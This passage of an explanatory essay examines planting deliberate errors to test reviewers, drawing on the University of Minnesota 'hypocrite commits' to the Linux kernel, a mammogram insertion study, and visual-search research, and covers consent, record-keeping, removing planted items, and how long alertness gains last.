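Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, review proposed changes (patches) before adding them. HotHardware's *Linux Technical Advisory Board Issues Findings On UMN's Shady Kernel Conundrum* recounts that in August 2020, University of Minnesota researchers submitted deliberately flawed patches under false identities to find out whether someone could slip security weaknesses into open-source software. They called these patches "hypocrite commits".

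The dispute escalated in April 2021, when the senior kernel developer Greg Kroah-Hartman barred the university from contributing. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Linux Foundation Has a Few Demands for Banned University*, the patches that prompted the ban came from a separate project meant to identify bugs automatically. The university had submitted nearly 400 bug fixes since 2018, and maintainers now had reason to doubt all of them.

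The Linux Foundation's Technical Advisory Board reviewed the researchers' known patches and found that none of the deliberately flawed code had reached the main version of the kernel. This is reassuring, but it doesn't show how often maintainers caught the flaws, because a patch can also stall when a maintainer dislikes its style or never gets round to reading it.

The researchers apologised. According to LWN's *The TAB report on the UMN affair*, the board's recommendations included an internal review process for patches and a document on best practice for researchers.

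### Consent, records and removal

The mammogram study shows that reviewers can consent to a test without knowing which items are part of it. The hospital's ethics board approved the study, and all 14 radiologists agreed in writing to take part. The journal editors and Linux maintainers did not consent. Bohannon had a case for secrecy, since he could hardly have warned the editors he suspected of not reading submissions. The Minnesota researchers would have done better to ask a few senior kernel developers to approve and oversee the test without telling the other maintainers. Phoronix's *University of Minnesota Linux "Hypocrite Commit" Researchers Publish Open Letter* describes complaints that the work had little outside oversight and wasted maintainers' time. For paid raters, the contract can state that some items are tests and whether the results affect pay.

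Anyone planting errors also needs to keep a complete record of them, including every account used to submit work, and make it available to someone outside the research team. Bohannon published his papers and correspondence online. After the Minnesota dispute, the Linux board had to ask the university for details of all its contributions. The board's report still missed an account from which a visiting student had sent four patches, according to the University of Minnesota's *Statement from Computer Science & Engineering confirming Linux Technical Advisory Board findings* (2021). The student meant the patches to fix bugs, but without a complete record the maintainers couldn't tell sound contributions from planted ones.

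Researchers must remove planted errors before anyone relies on the work. Evans and colleagues blocked the inserted mammograms from official reporting, and radiologists learned that a scan was a test only when they tried to file an abnormal result for it. Bohannon e-mailed each journal that accepted his paper, explained that it had a fatal flaw and withdrew it. Blocking is safer, because withdrawal fails if the e-mail doesn't arrive or the journal publishes first.

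Feedback used to train language models needs the same protection. The company should remove test judgements from it, or replace them with the known correct answers, so that training does not reward a planted error.

### How long warned reviewers search harder

If people search harder once they know that tests are coming, asking for their consent will make the measured miss rate too low. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had agreed to take part, yet they still missed 30% of the inserted cancers over the next nine months. They might have missed even more without the warning, but the study had no unwarned group for comparison.

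Encountering planted targets has a clearer effect. In one experiment by Becker and colleagues, 81 students searched screens of letters for a T or an O. Each target appeared in 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers then mixed in extra trials that always contained a target, usually the same letter. The hit rate for that letter in ordinary trials rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. The hit rate for the other letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, which was not significant. The gain did not depend on telling students whether they had found the planted targets. In another experiment, students became no better at finding a target that never appeared in the extra trials.

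If code review works similarly, a company that plants only loop errors may train its reviewers to look for loop errors without helping them catch more misread requests. The researchers also added 50 planted targets for every 30 ordinary ones, and few review teams could plant errors at that rate.

Evidence on how long the benefit lasts comes mostly from single experiments. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which a short burst of frequent targets, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets in later blocks where targets were rare. But *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that such bursts also increased false alarms, so part of the gain came from people needing less evidence to report a target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

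The best evidence over longer periods comes from airports. Becker and colleagues cite research in which screeners detected more threats at airports that had adopted threat image projection than at those that had not, and found the work more engaging. The airports may have differed in other ways. If the benefit comes from making threats seem more common, as Becker and colleagues argue, it should last while projections keep appearing and fade after they stop. The effect of a warning would probably also fade after months without an error, though none of these studies tracked that.

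This makes it difficult to use the same planted errors both to measure reviewers and to keep them alert. Evans and colleagues inserted scans slowly to avoid changing how the radiologists worked, but each radiologist saw only seven or eight, too few to judge anyone individually. An employer who wants to know what reviewers normally miss should plant errors rarely and pool the results. Planting more errors, of more kinds, may help reviewers catch real ones, but the measured hit rate will probably be higher than their normal rate.
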